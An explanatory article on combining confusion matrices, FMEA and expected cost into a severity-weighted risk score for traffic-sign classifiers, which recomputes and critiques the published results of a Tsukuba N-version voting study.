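# Turning a classifier's confusion matrix into a safety risk score

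## What is a confusion matrix, and what does "risk" mean?

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph of a road sign "Stop" or "speed limit 30", or a medical scan "tumour" or "no tumour". To test a classifier, engineers run it on items whose true class they already know and count its mistakes. To calculate a safety risk score, they weight each kind of mistake by how much harm it could do, then add up the weighted mistakes. The method combines the confusion matrix, a table of test errors used in psychology and machine learning, with the definition of risk in safety engineering, which covers both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Its best-documented uses are in automated driving. Traffic signs are a convenient example because the list of classes is short and any driver can see that some confusions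 are worse than others.

### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each answer the classifier can give. Each cell holds the number of test items of that row's class that received that column's answer, so correct answers lie on the diagonal and errors everywhere else. (Some authors swap rows and columns, which is worth checking before reading a published matrix.) Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 images of three signs, and that a classifier produces these imaginary counts:

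| True sign | Answer: Stop | Answer: 30 | Answer: 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 98 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Limit 30 | 0 | 396 | 4 | 400 |
| Limit 80 | 0 | 10 | 490 | 500 |

The classifier gets 984 images right, so its accuracy is 98.4% and its error rate is 1.6%. Accuracy counts all 16 errors alike, but a car that misreads a Stop sign as an 80 limit may enter a junction at speed, while a car that misreads an 80 limit as a 30 will mostly hold up the traffic behind it. A second classifier that misread 30 as 80 ten times and 80 as 30 only four times, with the same two Stop signs wrong, would also have an accuracy of 98.4%.

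The matrix distinguishes these two classifiers, and IEEE's *Confusion matrices* calls such tables the main diagnostic tool in classification because they preserve the whole pattern of errors. Researchers still often publish the single figure. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reports a language-model-assisted review of the metrics in papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric, with a share above 50%, at both ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability.

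An error count in the matrix can be turned into a rate in two ways. Dividing it by the total number of test items gives the joint error probability, the share of all test items that belong to one class but that the classifier assigned to another. Dividing it by its row total gives the conditional error rate, the share of items in the first class that the classifier assigned to the second.

| Error | Count | Joint error probability | Conditional error rate |
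|---|---|---|---|
| Stop read as 80 | 2 | 2/1,000 = 0.002 | 2/100 = 2% |
| 30 read as 80 | 4 | 4/1,000 = 0.004 | 4/400 = 1% |
| 80 read as 30 | 10 | 10/1,000 = 0.010 | 10/500 = 2% |

The classifier misreads 2% of Stop signs and 2% of limit 80 signs. The class mix is the proportions in which the true classes occur in the test set, here 10% Stop, 40% limit 30 and 50% limit 80. Multiplying a class's share by its conditional error rate gives the joint error probability, which is 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 for Stop signs and 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.010 for limit 80 signs. The joint probability of reading an 80 as a 30 is therefore five times that of reading a Stop as an 80, only because the test set has five times as many 80 signs.

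So the joint figure depends on both the classifier and how many images of each sign the collectors gathered. If they had gathered 500 Stop signs and 100 eighties, the same classifier would have made about 10 errors on Stop signs and about 2 on eighties, with no change in its error rate for either sign.

### Risk as safety engineers define it

In ordinary speech, risk often means just the chance that something bad will happen, but engineers also include how severe the harm would be. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". FAME's *Risk* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, describes this definition as the current consensus. This wording is older than ISO 26262. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the International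 Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, takes it from a 1999 guide to writing safety standards. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the European Union's AI Act, uses almost the same words.

"Combination" is looser than "product", and engineers following ISO 26262 do not multiply probability by severity. According to O'Reilly's *Determining Risk in Automotive Applications*, they estimate the two separately and combine them with controllability, roughly how well the people involved could still avert the harm. This produces a grade rather than a numerical risk. The grade, called an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, determines which of the standard's requirements apply.

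The standards also differ on which harms count and whether to add up the risks, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains. ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to persons. UL 4600, written specifically for autonomous vehicles, uses the broader term "loss", which includes harm to property, animals and the environment. According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers working under ISO 26262 in practice assess hazards one at a time and call the system safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk; the standard does not explicitly require them to quantify the system's net risk. UL 4600 highly recommends summing the risks. A score that adds up every kind of misclassification is closer to UL 4600 on this point, though it covers one component rather than a whole vehicle.

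All of these definitions concern the probability of harm or loss, whereas a confusion matrix contains the probability of a wrong answer. A car can misread a sign without anyone getting hurt. Calling a weighted sum of misreadings a risk therefore treats the chance of a misreading as if it were the chance of an injury.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The habit of multiplying comes from failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, a procedure in which engineers list the ways a system could fail and rank them. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a study of the method in health care, sets out the usual steps. A team drawn from several disciplines picks a high-risk process, charts it, and identifies the possible failures with their causes and effects. The team then scores each failure, usually on ten-point scales with a written description for each number, for:

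- severity, how serious the resulting injury or impact could be;
- probability, how likely the failure is to occur;
- detection, how likely someone is to notice the failure before it does harm.

The risk priority number is the product of the three scores. In the version that PTC's *RPNs* describes, the failures that are hardest to detect score 10 on the detection scale, which a newcomer could read the other way round. The priority number runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

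If a classifier misreads a Stop sign as a speed limit of 80, a team might score the failure 10 for severity, 2 for probability and 10 for detection, because no one checks the reading before the car acts on it. The product is 200. A nuisance with severity 2, probability 10 and detection 10 also comes to 200, so the two failures rank equally even though only the first could kill someone. Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA* reports that the joint handbook of the American and German car-industry associations dropped the priority number in 2019 because of its documented mathematical problems, and replaced it with tables in which engineers look up a priority for each combination of scores.

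There is little basis for giving a classifier a detection score. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) leaves it out because its system reads camera images in real time, and calculates risk as probability times severity. In a conventional FMEA, the probability score is often a rating that the team agrees on. For a classifier, it is a frequency measured from the confusion matrix, while severity is still a matter of judgement. For example, if a Stop sign is misread in 0.2% of all test images, the probability is 0.002.

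### Expected cost

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, leads to the same sum by another route. Give every pair of true class and decision a cost, and average the costs over all the decisions a classifier made in the test. The average is the expected cost. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, writes it in two equivalent forms, which with slightly different letters are

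$$EC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}N_{ij} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}\,P_i\,q_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of test items, $N_{ij}$ is the count in row $i$ and column $j$ of the confusion matrix, $c_{ij}$ is the cost of decision $j$ when the true class is $i$, and $P_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the class mix. Off the diagonal, $q_{ij}$ is the conditional error rate. On the diagonal, it is the rate of correct answers, which normally have zero cost. The product $P_i q_{ij}$ is again the joint probability.

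The decisions need not match the classes. In Ferrer's medical example, the classes are "tumour" and "no tumour", while the decisions are to operate, to send the patient home or to do more tests. In most of the literature on traffic signs, the decision is simply the name of a sign.

If every error has a cost of 1 and every correct answer has a cost of 0, the toy classifier's expected cost is (2 + 4 + 10)/1,000 = 0.016, which is its error rate. Reporting accuracy therefore means implicitly assuming that all errors have the same cost.

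The balanced error rate, a common remedy for lopsided test sets, is the plain average of the classes' error rates, here (2% + 1% + 2%)/3, or about 1.67%. Ferrer shows that it too is an expected cost, one that assumes the cost of an error is inversely proportional to the frequency of the true class. In the toy matrix, this makes misreading a Stop sign five times as costly as misreading an 80 sign (3.33 against 0.67). The higher cost for Stop signs suits a safety engineer, but it arises only because Stop signs are rare in this test set. If they were common, the balanced error rate would assign a low cost to misreading them.

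It is more direct to choose the costs with harm in mind. Suppose that a safety team gives a weight of 10 to reading a Stop as an 80, 10 to reading a 30 as an 80, and 1 to reading an 80 as a 30. Such numbers are severity weights, and the resulting sum is the risk score R, in which lower is better:

$$R = \frac{2\times10 + 4\times10 + 10\times1}{1000} = \frac{20+40+10}{1000} = 0.07$$

Because the mildest error has weight 1, an R of 0.07 means that the errors in 1,000 images weigh as much as 70 mild ones. It does not mean a 7% chance of an error or an accident. Weighting the errors also changes which kind contributes most. Reading an 80 as a 30 accounts for 10 of the 16 errors but only a seventh of the score, while the 4 cases of a 30 read as an 80 account for more than half of it.

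The second classifier from earlier, with the same accuracy of 98.4%, scores (20 + 100 + 4)/1,000 = 0.124. Accuracy and R can also rank models differently. A cautious classifier might get every Stop sign right, read one 30 as an 80, and read 30 of the 80s as 30. Its accuracy would be lower, at 96.9%, but its risk score would be better, at 0.04. Whether it is the safer of the two depends on whether reading a 30 as an 80 is ten times as bad as reading an 80 as a 30, which can't be determined from the matrix.

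### How the pieces came together

The confusion matrix and the idea of risk are both old and developed in separate fields. Psychologists used confusion matrices to study perception, with people as the classifiers. When van der Heijden, Malhas and van den Roovaart looked for a matrix of how people confuse capital letters, they found only two that roughly suited them: one by Townsend from 1971, based on 3,900 observations, and one by Gilmore and colleagues from 1979, based on 31,200. Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, was among the early researchers who applied confusion matrices to machines.

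Costs for wrong predictions go back further, at least to a paper that Angstrom published in 1922, in which perfect prediction is the zero-cost baseline. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* takes its cost model from that paper. Much later, *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* considered classifiers whose users do not yet know the costs or the class mix. It proves that, whatever these turn out to be, some classifier with the lowest expected cost lies on the outer edge of a plot of true alarms against false alarms. Ferrer finds that expected cost appears in every textbook on statistical learning but rarely in machine-learning papers. The main exception is speech processing, where the US standards institute NIST uses it in its periodic evaluations of systems that recognise speakers and languages.

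The origin of FMEA is less clear. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates it to 1949 and notes that some writers credit Ford with creating it in 1977, although both Ford and Toyota were using it before then. A history published by DSI (2017) traces the first formal methods to the aerospace industry of the early 1960s. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1966) gave guidelines for the Apollo program. The Society of Automotive Engineers published an aerospace procedure in 1967, and a US military standard for ships followed in 1974. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced the ships standard with one for all its departments and agencies.

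Once carmakers wanted neural networks to recognise what was on the road, the lines met. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, proposed a set of measures for networks in automated driving, one of which was a confusion matrix with safety weights. Cheng and colleagues, who worked at the Bavarian research institute fortiss and the car-parts maker Denso, did not claim the weighting itself as new and called it standard in machine learning. Their contribution was a way to choose the weights, by how each confusion bears on safety in traffic. They gave the penalties as plus signs:

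| True class | Taken for a pedestrian | Taken for a vehicle | Taken for background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | correct | ++ | ++++ |
| Vehicle | + | correct | +++ |
| Background | + | + | correct |

A network gets the heaviest penalty for misclassifying a pedestrian or cyclist as empty background, since these people have no protection and the error can easily threaten a life. The opposite error, detecting a pedestrian where there is none, gets a single plus. The table is deliberately asymmetric because swapping the true class and the predicted class changes the danger. Cheng and colleagues also suggested using the same penalties in training, so that a network learns to avoid the more dangerous confusions in particular.

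Plus signs rank the errors but don't show how much worse one is than another. Four plus signs could mean four times as bad as one, or a thousand times, so the table can't produce a score until someone chooses the numbers. Later proposals for traffic signs assign a number to each error. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) assigns a cost to each misreading and calculates the average loss in the worst cases, whereas expected cost averages over all cases. Gao and colleagues assign a severity level to every possible confusion between signs and a number to each level, then add up the results much as in the toy example.

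## How is the matrix turned into one risk score?

*Safety-Aware Weighted Voting for N-version Traffic Sign Recognition System*, a 2024 workshop paper by Gao, Wen and Machida of the University of Tsukuba in Japan, describes one such risk score. They wanted three neural networks to vote on what a traffic sign was, with the safer networks' votes counting for more, so they needed a number for how safe each network was. Their longer 2025 paper restates the method with the same figures and adds experiments.

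### The worksheet

The work starts with an FMEA worksheet, which lists eight ways in which a sign recognition system can fail, along with their causes and effects:

1. It mistakes one sign for another.
2. It gives no output, for example because the software crashes.
3. It answers too late.
4. The hardware fails.
5. An attacker breaks into the system or tampers with its data.
6. Someone alters an input on purpose so that the network misreads it.
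7. It gets no input, for example because fog or dirt blocks the camera.
8. It wakes up late, and the car ignores the signs it passes in the meantime.

Only the first failure enters the score. A confusion matrix could hardly supply the rest, as it has no column for "no answer" and no record of how long an answer took. A system with a perfect risk score of 0 could therefore still miss a Stop sign in fog. (The 2025 paper does examine the sixth failure, by recalculating the score on deliberately altered images.)

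Gao and colleagues drop FMEA's detection score because the system operates in real time. That is a fair reason to assume that no person will check a reading before the car acts on it, but some misreadings may still be easier to catch than others. A car with a digital map might reject a limit of 120 on a residential street, while a 60 misread as a 70 would probably get through.

### The severity matrix

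The next step is to give every possible confusion a severity level. Level 0 means no danger at all, as when the system reads a pedestrian crossing sign as a school crossing sign. Level 1 means a negative influence that is unlikely to cause an accident. Level 2 means that the confusion can lead to a serious accident, and the example given is a limit of 30 read as 80. Gao and colleagues illustrate the levels with five signs:

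| True sign | Read as 60 | Read as 120 | Read as Stop | Read as Danger | Read as Go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 60 | correct | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit 120 | 2 | correct | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop | 2 | 2 | correct | 0 | 0 |
| Danger | 1 | 1 | 0 | correct | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | correct |

An error's level can depend on its direction. For instance, reading a speed limit of 60 as "Go right" is level 1, while reading "Go right" as a speed limit of 60 is level 0.

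The full matrix covers 43 kinds of German sign, so it has 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible confusions. Of these, 104 (about 6%) are at level 2, by a count of the published entries. In most of the 104, the system either reads a speed limit as a very different limit or confuses it with Stop or No entry. In most of the rest, it confuses two compulsory direction signs, such as reading "Go left" as "Go right", or reads a No entry sign as one of these directions.

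### From counts to a score

The remaining steps are mechanical. With $C_{ij}$ for the count in row $i$ and column $j$ of the confusion matrix, the joint error probability is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_{k}\sum_{l} C_{kl}}$$

$P_{ij}$ is a joint probability rather than a conditional error rate, because its denominator is the number of images in the whole test set, not the number of images of sign $i$. Gao and colleagues describe it as the probability of classifying an instance of class $i$ as class $j$, which sounds like the conditional rate.

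A severity weight then replaces each severity level. The method allows any weights that don't fall as the level rises. For the experiment, Gao and colleagues chose 0 for level 0, 1 for level 1 and 10 for level 2, with the stated aim of penalising level 2 errors. Correct answers get 0. Writing $S_{ij}$ for the weight of reading sign $i$ as sign $j$, the risk score is

$$R = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} S_{ij}P_{ij}$$

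Each cell in the table of weights is multiplied by the cell in the same position in the table of probabilities (the "element-wise product"), and R is the sum of the results. R is the expected loss from decision theory, with only three possible loss values.

Because every probability has the same denominator, the formula reduces to something that fits on the back of an envelope. If a classifier makes $n_2$ errors at level 2 and $n_1$ at level 1 on $N$ test images, then

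$$R = \frac{10\,n_2 + n_1}{N}$$

The last step turns R into a safety score, in which higher is better:

$$\text{Safety score} = \frac{1}{1+R}$$

A classifier with no errors above level 0 has a safety score of 1, or 100%. A lower R always gives a higher safety score, so the conversion never changes the order of two classifiers, but it does change how large the differences between them look. For example, doubling R from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers the safety score only from 98.0% to 96.2%.

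Readers may also compare the safety score with accuracy because both are percentages, but the two are on different scales. Even if every error had a weight of 1, a classifier with an accuracy of 94.17% would get a safety score of 1/(1 + 0.0583), or 94.49%. With these weights, the safety score can't fall below 1/11, or about 9%, because R is at most 10.

### The experiment

Gao and colleagues tested the method on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built it from about ten hours of video recorded in daytime on German roads (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). It has 51,840 images in 43 classes, with 12,630 in the test set. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's dataset page, each image contains one traffic sign with a narrow border around it. The classifier therefore never has to find a sign in a street scene, so the confusion matrix would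 not include signs that a car failed to notice.

The collectors' choices affected how many images each class has. A car that passes a sign slowly records more pictures of it, and Stallkamp and colleagues note that this would have favoured Stop signs, Give way signs and low speed limits. To avoid this, they kept exactly 30 images of each physical sign. They also left out any class with fewer than nine physical signs. The classes in the benchmark are still unequal in size. Since R uses joint probabilities, misreading a sign that is common in the benchmark adds more to the score than misreading a rare one at the same rate.

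The three networks, AlexNet (2012), VGG16 (2014) and EfficientNetB0 (2019), are well-known designs for image recognition. Gao and colleagues chose them for their high accuracy and modest computing needs, and trained each on the same GTSRB training images. They then split the test set into two halves of 6,315 images each. They used one half to measure each network's risk score and set its voting weight, and the other to evaluate the networks, alone and combined.

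The combinations differ in how they count votes:

- In majority voting, each network names one sign, and a sign needs at least two of the three votes to win.
- In weighted voting, each network still names one sign, but its vote counts in proportion to a weight.
- In simple soft voting, each network gives a probability for every possible sign, and the sign with the highest total wins.
- In weighted soft voting, a weight multiplies each network's probabilities before the system adds them up.

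Soft voting can overturn a majority that has low confidence. Suppose two networks give "80" a probability of 55% and "30" a probability of 45%, while a third gives them 10% and 90%. A majority vote returns 80, but soft voting returns 30 because the probabilities add up to 1.2 for 80 and 1.8 for 30.

Gao and colleagues set the voting weights in two ways. In their own method, each network's weight is inversely proportional to its risk score. For comparison, they gave the severity matrix and the confusion matrices to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to propose weights. They tried several prompts and report the one that worked best.

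One weakness of this design is that halving the test set almost certainly put images of the same physical sign in both halves. The 12,630 test images show only 421 signs, with 30 images of each, and Stallkamp and colleagues had shuffled them and removed the information about which ones belonged together. When they created the benchmark, they had kept all 30 images of a sign in the same part, since otherwise the parts would not be statistically independent. The voting weights were thus tuned on many of the signs later used to evaluate them, which could make the weighted combinations look slightly better than they are. The results for the three individual networks are unaffected, because those networks were trained on images of other signs.

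### Recomputing the published scores

Gao and colleagues print the number of severe (level 2) and minor (level 1) errors for every system, so anyone can check the scores. AlexNet made 45 severe and 155 minor errors on the 6,315 evaluation images:

$$R = \frac{45\times10 + 155\times1}{6315} = \frac{605}{6315} = 0.0958 \qquad \frac{1}{1+0.0958} = 0.9126$$

The published safety score of 91.26% agrees with this result. Severe errors contribute 450 of the 605 points in AlexNet's risk score, or about three quarters. AlexNet's answers were correct, or harmless under the severity matrix, for 96.8% of the images. The 91.26% is not a share of any set of images.

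The table below shows the same calculation for all nine systems. The columns for R and the recomputed safety score are calculated from the printed counts.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Severe | Minor | R | Safety, recomputed (%) | Safety, published (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17 | 45 | 155 | 0.0958 | 91.26 | 91.26 |
| VGG16 | 97.37 | 20 | 62 | 0.0415 | 96.02 | 96.02 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13 | 17 | 27 | 0.0312 | 96.97 | 96.98 |
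| Majority voting | 97.88 | 17 | 56 | 0.0358 | 96.54 | 96.69 |
| Weighted voting | 97.13 | 16 | 27 | 0.0296 | 97.12 | 96.96 |
| Simple soft voting | 98.32 | 14 | 47 | 0.0296 | 97.12 | 97.12 |
| Weighted soft voting | 98.40 | 11 | 24 | 0.0212 | 97.92 | 97.92 |
| Weighted voting, GPT-4o weights | 98.24 | 15 | 42 | 0.0304 | 97.05 | 97.05 |
| Weighted soft voting, GPT-4o weights | 98.50 | 13 | 42 | 0.0272 | 97.35 | 97.35 |

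Seven of the nine rows match, counting EfficientNetB0, which differs by 0.01, but the rows for majority voting and weighted voting don't. For majority voting, 16 severe errors instead of 17 would give exactly the published 96.69%, so the most likely explanation is a mistake in one of the two figures.

The row for weighted voting seems to contain misprints. EfficientNetB0 received a voting weight of 0.573, more than the other two networks combined, so it wins every weighted vote in which each network names a single sign. The combined system should therefore give the same answers as EfficientNetB0 alone, and the two rows should be identical. But the printed accuracy is 97.13% for weighted voting and 98.13% for EfficientNetB0, a difference of one digit, and the severe errors and safety score also differ slightly. When Gao and colleagues later repeated the test with a new split, the two rows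 did agree, which also suggests misprints in the first results. As printed, weighted voting is less accurate than VGG16 but clearly safer, which would be a strong argument for the risk score if the figures were correct.

Part of the weighted schemes' advantage over majority voting comes from a better tie-break. When all three networks disagree, Gao and colleagues' majority vote uses the answer from AlexNet, the weakest of the three. The GPT-4o weights are 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419, so any two networks can still outvote the third. The results can therefore differ from majority voting only when all three disagree, in which case the weighted vote uses EfficientNetB0's answer. That change alone raises accuracy from 97.88% to 98.24%, reducing errors from 134 to 111.

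### What the score adds to accuracy

Ranking the systems by accuracy puts weighted soft voting with GPT-4o's weights on top, at 98.50%, ahead of weighted soft voting with weights from the risk scores, at 98.40%. Ranking them by safety score reverses the two, with 97.35% against 97.92%. (The text of the 2025 paper credits the risk-based version with the highest accuracy as well, but its own table gives that to the GPT-4o version.)

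The reason becomes visible once the errors are sorted by level. One image is about 0.016% of the evaluation set, so an accuracy printed to two decimal places is enough to work out the total number of errors. Subtracting the severe and minor errors leaves those at level 0:

| System | All errors | Severe | Minor | Level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 368 | 45 | 155 | 168 |
| VGG16 | 166 | 20 | 62 | 84 |
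| EfficientNetB0 | 118 | 17 | 27 | 74 |
| Weighted soft voting | 101 | 11 | 24 | 66 |
| Weighted soft voting, GPT-4o weights | 95 | 13 | 42 | 40 |

The version with GPT-4o's weights makes six fewer errors, but 55 of its errors have a nonzero weight, compared with 35 for the risk-based version, and its R is 28% higher. If the severity levels are sound, a carmaker who chose between them by accuracy would pick the more dangerous version.

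This is the only pair that changes places. Accuracy and the safety score rank the other systems in the same order, from simple soft voting down to AlexNet, if we set aside the doubtful row for weighted voting. That isn't surprising, since a network that makes far fewer mistakes usually makes fewer of every kind. AlexNet has more than three times as many errors as EfficientNetB0 and also more severe ones. The score matters mostly when systems have similar accuracies, as is common when engineers compare the best candidates.

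The weights also determine how many minor errors count as much as one severe error. Simple soft voting makes three fewer severe errors than EfficientNetB0 but 20 more minor ones. Because a severe error counts as much as ten minor ones, soft voting has fewer weighted points, 187 against 197. If a severe error had a weight of 5, EfficientNetB0 would have fewer, 112 against 117.

A few images can change the score substantially. Going from EfficientNetB0 to weighted soft voting lowers the total from 197 points to 134, and six severe errors account for 60 of those 63 points. The score can also vary considerably between sets of images when the network stays the same. On the half of the test set used to set the voting weights, EfficientNetB0 had an accuracy of 98.53% and a safety score of 98.14%, which correspond to about 93 errors and 120 points. On the evaluation half, it made 118 errors, about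 a quarter more, and scored 197 points, nearly two thirds more.

### What the score leaves out

Errors at level 0 have no effect on the safety score R, however many a network makes. They make up 46% of AlexNet's mistakes (168 errors) and 63% of EfficientNetB0's.

The severity matrix includes a general "Danger" warning sign and 13 more specific ones for hazards such as bends, slippery roads, roadworks, pedestrians and animals. It assigns level 0 to misreading any of the specific signs as "Danger". A classifier that labelled them all "Danger" would therefore lose a lot of accuracy, but its risk score would not rise.

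A zero weight for confusing one warning sign with another can be defended if the car responds to all of them by slowing down and monitoring its surroundings more closely. But a car that looks for children after a school crossing sign and reduces its cornering speed after a bend sign would need to distinguish the two. Some of the other zeros are harder to defend, such as the one for reading "Give way" as "Priority road". A small positive weight, say 0.1, would at least keep such errors in the sum. Gao and colleagues partly make up for the loss by reporting accuracy next to the safety score, which lets readers work out the number of level 0 errors.

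R also doesn't show which confusions produced it. AlexNet's 45 severe errors could be Stop signs read as speed limits, left arrows read as right arrows, or limits of 120 read as 60, and the score would be 0.0958 in every case. An engineer who wants to fix the network has to go back to the confusion matrix. The workshop paper includes the full severity matrix but only the number of errors at each level, not the confusion matrices. Readers can therefore recalculate every score with weights other than 1 and 10, but they can't recalculate it with a particular confusion moved to a different level, because the paper doesn't show how often that confusion occurred.

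## Where do the severity weights come from, and how much do they decide?

Every severity weight combines two judgements. The first is which level an error belongs to, for instance that reading a limit of 30 as 80 is level 2. The second is how much each level counts, for instance that one level 2 error counts as much as ten level 1 errors. Gao and colleagues made both judgements themselves and don't report asking any outside raters. They published both, so readers can check each one separately.

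### Which level does an error belong to?

The toy example with three signs gave a weight of 1 to reading an 80 as a 30, because a slow car mostly just holds up the traffic behind it. Gao and colleagues put this error at level 2, which gives it a weight of 10. Changing that one weight has a large effect on the three imaginary classifiers:

| Toy classifier | R if "80 read as 30" weighs 1 | R if it weighs 10 |
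|---|---|---|
| First (10 such errors) | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Second (4 such errors) | 0.124 | 0.16 |
| Cautious (30 such errors) | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The first two classifiers now tie, and the cautious one goes from best to worst, although none of them has changed a single answer.

Both ratings are defensible. The FMEA worksheet lists sudden braking among the possible effects of a misread sign, and a car that brakes hard from 80 to 30 on a fast road could be hit from behind. Gao and colleagues rate smaller drops as less severe. Reading an 80 as a 50 is level 1, while reading a 50 as an 80 is level 2.

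Other entries are harder to explain:

| True sign | Read as | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Go straight, or Go right | 0 |
| Stop | Danger (general warning) | 0 |
| Stop | Snow warning | 1 |
| Stop | Priority road | 1 |
| Stop | Any speed limit | 2 |
| Give way | Priority road | 0 |
| Give way | Stop | 1 |
| No entry | Go straight | 2 |

The ratings put misreading a Stop sign as "Go straight" at level 0, which is supposed to mean no danger at all. But a car that makes this mistake may cross the junction without stopping. A classifier could misread every Stop sign in the test set this way without adding anything to its risk score. The ratings treat mistaking a Stop sign for a snow warning as worse, even though a snow warning would at least make most cars slow down.

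The two entries for "Give way" look reversed. Mistaking the sign for "Priority road" is level 0, while mistaking it for a Stop sign is level 1. The first error could make a car proceed as if it had right of way when it should yield, whereas the second leads to an unnecessary stop.

Gao and colleagues probably rated the signs in groups. The rows for "Give way" and "No overtaking" are identical apart from the diagonal. Both signs are in a large group with "Priority road" and most of the warning signs, and every confusion within this group is level 0. Rating by group is a sensible way to fill in 1,806 cells, but it fails when two signs in the same group give opposite instructions.

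The 2025 paper provides an accidental test of how stable the ratings are. Gao and colleagues added a second dataset, ArTS, which has 24 kinds of Arabic traffic sign, and drew up a new severity matrix using the same three definitions. Some confusions appear in both:

| Confusion | German signs | Arabic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop read as "straight or right" | 0 | 1 |
| Stop read as "pedestrian crossing" | 0 | 1 |
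| Stop read as a speed limit | 2 | 2 |

This seems more likely to come from the same team judging the same case twice and reaching different answers than from differences between the roads.

A few wrongly rated errors could change the earlier results. Weighted soft voting beat the version with GPT-4o's weights by 134 points to 172, but 66 of its errors were rated level 0. If four of those were really severe, and none of the other system's 40 level 0 errors were, its total would rise to 174 and it would lose. Giving every level 0 error a weight of 1 would matter less, because the totals would become 200 and 212 and the order would stay the same.

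### The level depends on what the car does next

A misread sign causes harm only through what the car then does, so the same confusion can be severe in one car and harmless in another. For example, a car that reads a Stop sign as "Go straight" might treat this purely as a restriction on its route, keep its speed and drive into the crossing traffic. Another car might approach every junction slowly, check for other vehicles and give way to them. The confusion needs level 2 for the first car, but level 1 might be justified for the second.

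A car that obeys each new speed limit at once could brake dangerously after reading an 80 as a 30, but one that slows gradually and monitors the traffic behind it would mostly cause annoyance. A severity matrix therefore assumes a particular way of driving, even if no one has written it down. If a carmaker changes the software that plans the car's movements, it should review the matrix, even though the classifier makes the same errors as before.

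Writing the assumption down would also make the ratings more consistent. A team could first list what the car does after each of the 43 signs, such as halting, yielding, slowing down or keeping its speed. It would then rate pairs of responses instead of pairs of signs. With eight responses, there would be only 56 possible mix-ups to rate (8 × 7), and signs that produce the same response would be treated alike. If the car keeps its speed after both "Go straight" and "Priority road", mistaking a Stop sign for either one would get the same rating.

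### What is a level worth?

Like the plus signs of Cheng and colleagues, the levels 0, 1 and 2 put errors in order but don't show how far apart they are. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, explains the difference with three kinds of scale:

- An ordinal scale gives only an order, as the severity levels do.
- An interval scale also has equal steps, so that adding and subtracting make sense. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an example, since going from 10° to 20° is the same change as going from 20° to 30°.
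- A ratio scale also has a true zero, so that multiplying and dividing make sense. Length is an example. Four metres is twice as long as two metres, whereas 40°C isn't twice as hot as 20°C.

The product of a severity rank and a probability has no fixed meaning because it depends on how the ranks are numbered. Suppose a classifier makes one severe (level 2) error and three minor (level 1) errors in every 1,000 images. If the level numbers serve as weights, the severe error contributes 0.002 and the minor errors 0.003, so the minor errors look like the bigger problem. If the weights are 10 and 1 instead, the contributions are 0.010 and 0.003, and the severe error looks bigger. Both sets of weights preserve the order of the levels, which is all the method's formal definition requires.

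The weights have to express how much worse one error is than another. Choosing 1 and 10 implies that avoiding one severe error is worth accepting up to ten minor ones. Gao and colleagues give no evidence for choosing 10 rather than 5 or 50.

The size of the weights affects the safety score even when their ratio is fixed. Weights of 0.1 and 1 express the same relative severity as weights of 1 and 10, and they rank classifiers in the same order. But they would raise AlexNet's safety score from 91.26% to 99.05%, because the score is 1/(1+R) and R would be ten times smaller.

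### Finding the break-even weight

Lowering the weight of a severe error from 10 to 5 was enough to put EfficientNetB0 ahead of simple soft voting. The exact point at which they change places follows from their error counts, 17 severe and 27 minor for EfficientNetB0 against 14 and 47 for simple soft voting. If a severe error weighs $w$ times as much as a minor one, the two systems tie when

$$17w + 27 = 14w + 47 \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{47-27}{17-14} = \frac{20}{3} \approx 6.7$$

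EfficientNetB0 has a lower risk score than simple soft voting if the severity weight is below 6.7, and a higher one if it is above. The test results don't show whether the right weight is above or below 6.7.

The next table repeats the comparison for five of the systems. Each cell contains the weighted points, where lower is better. (Dividing by the 6,315 images would give R.)

| System | Severe | Minor | w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
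|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted soft voting | 11 | 24 | 35 | 79 | 134 | 1,124 |
| Weighted soft voting, GPT-4o weights | 13 | 42 | 55 | 107 | 172 | 1,342 |
| Simple soft voting | 14 | 47 | 61 | 117 | 187 | 1,447 |
| Weighted voting, GPT-4o weights | 15 | 42 | 57 | 117 | 192 | 1,542 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 17 | 27 | 44 | 112 | 197 | 1,727 |

EfficientNetB0 drops from second place to last as the weight rises from 1 to 10. Weighted soft voting makes the fewest errors of both kinds, so it comes first on these images whatever the weight. That result still depends on the levels being right.

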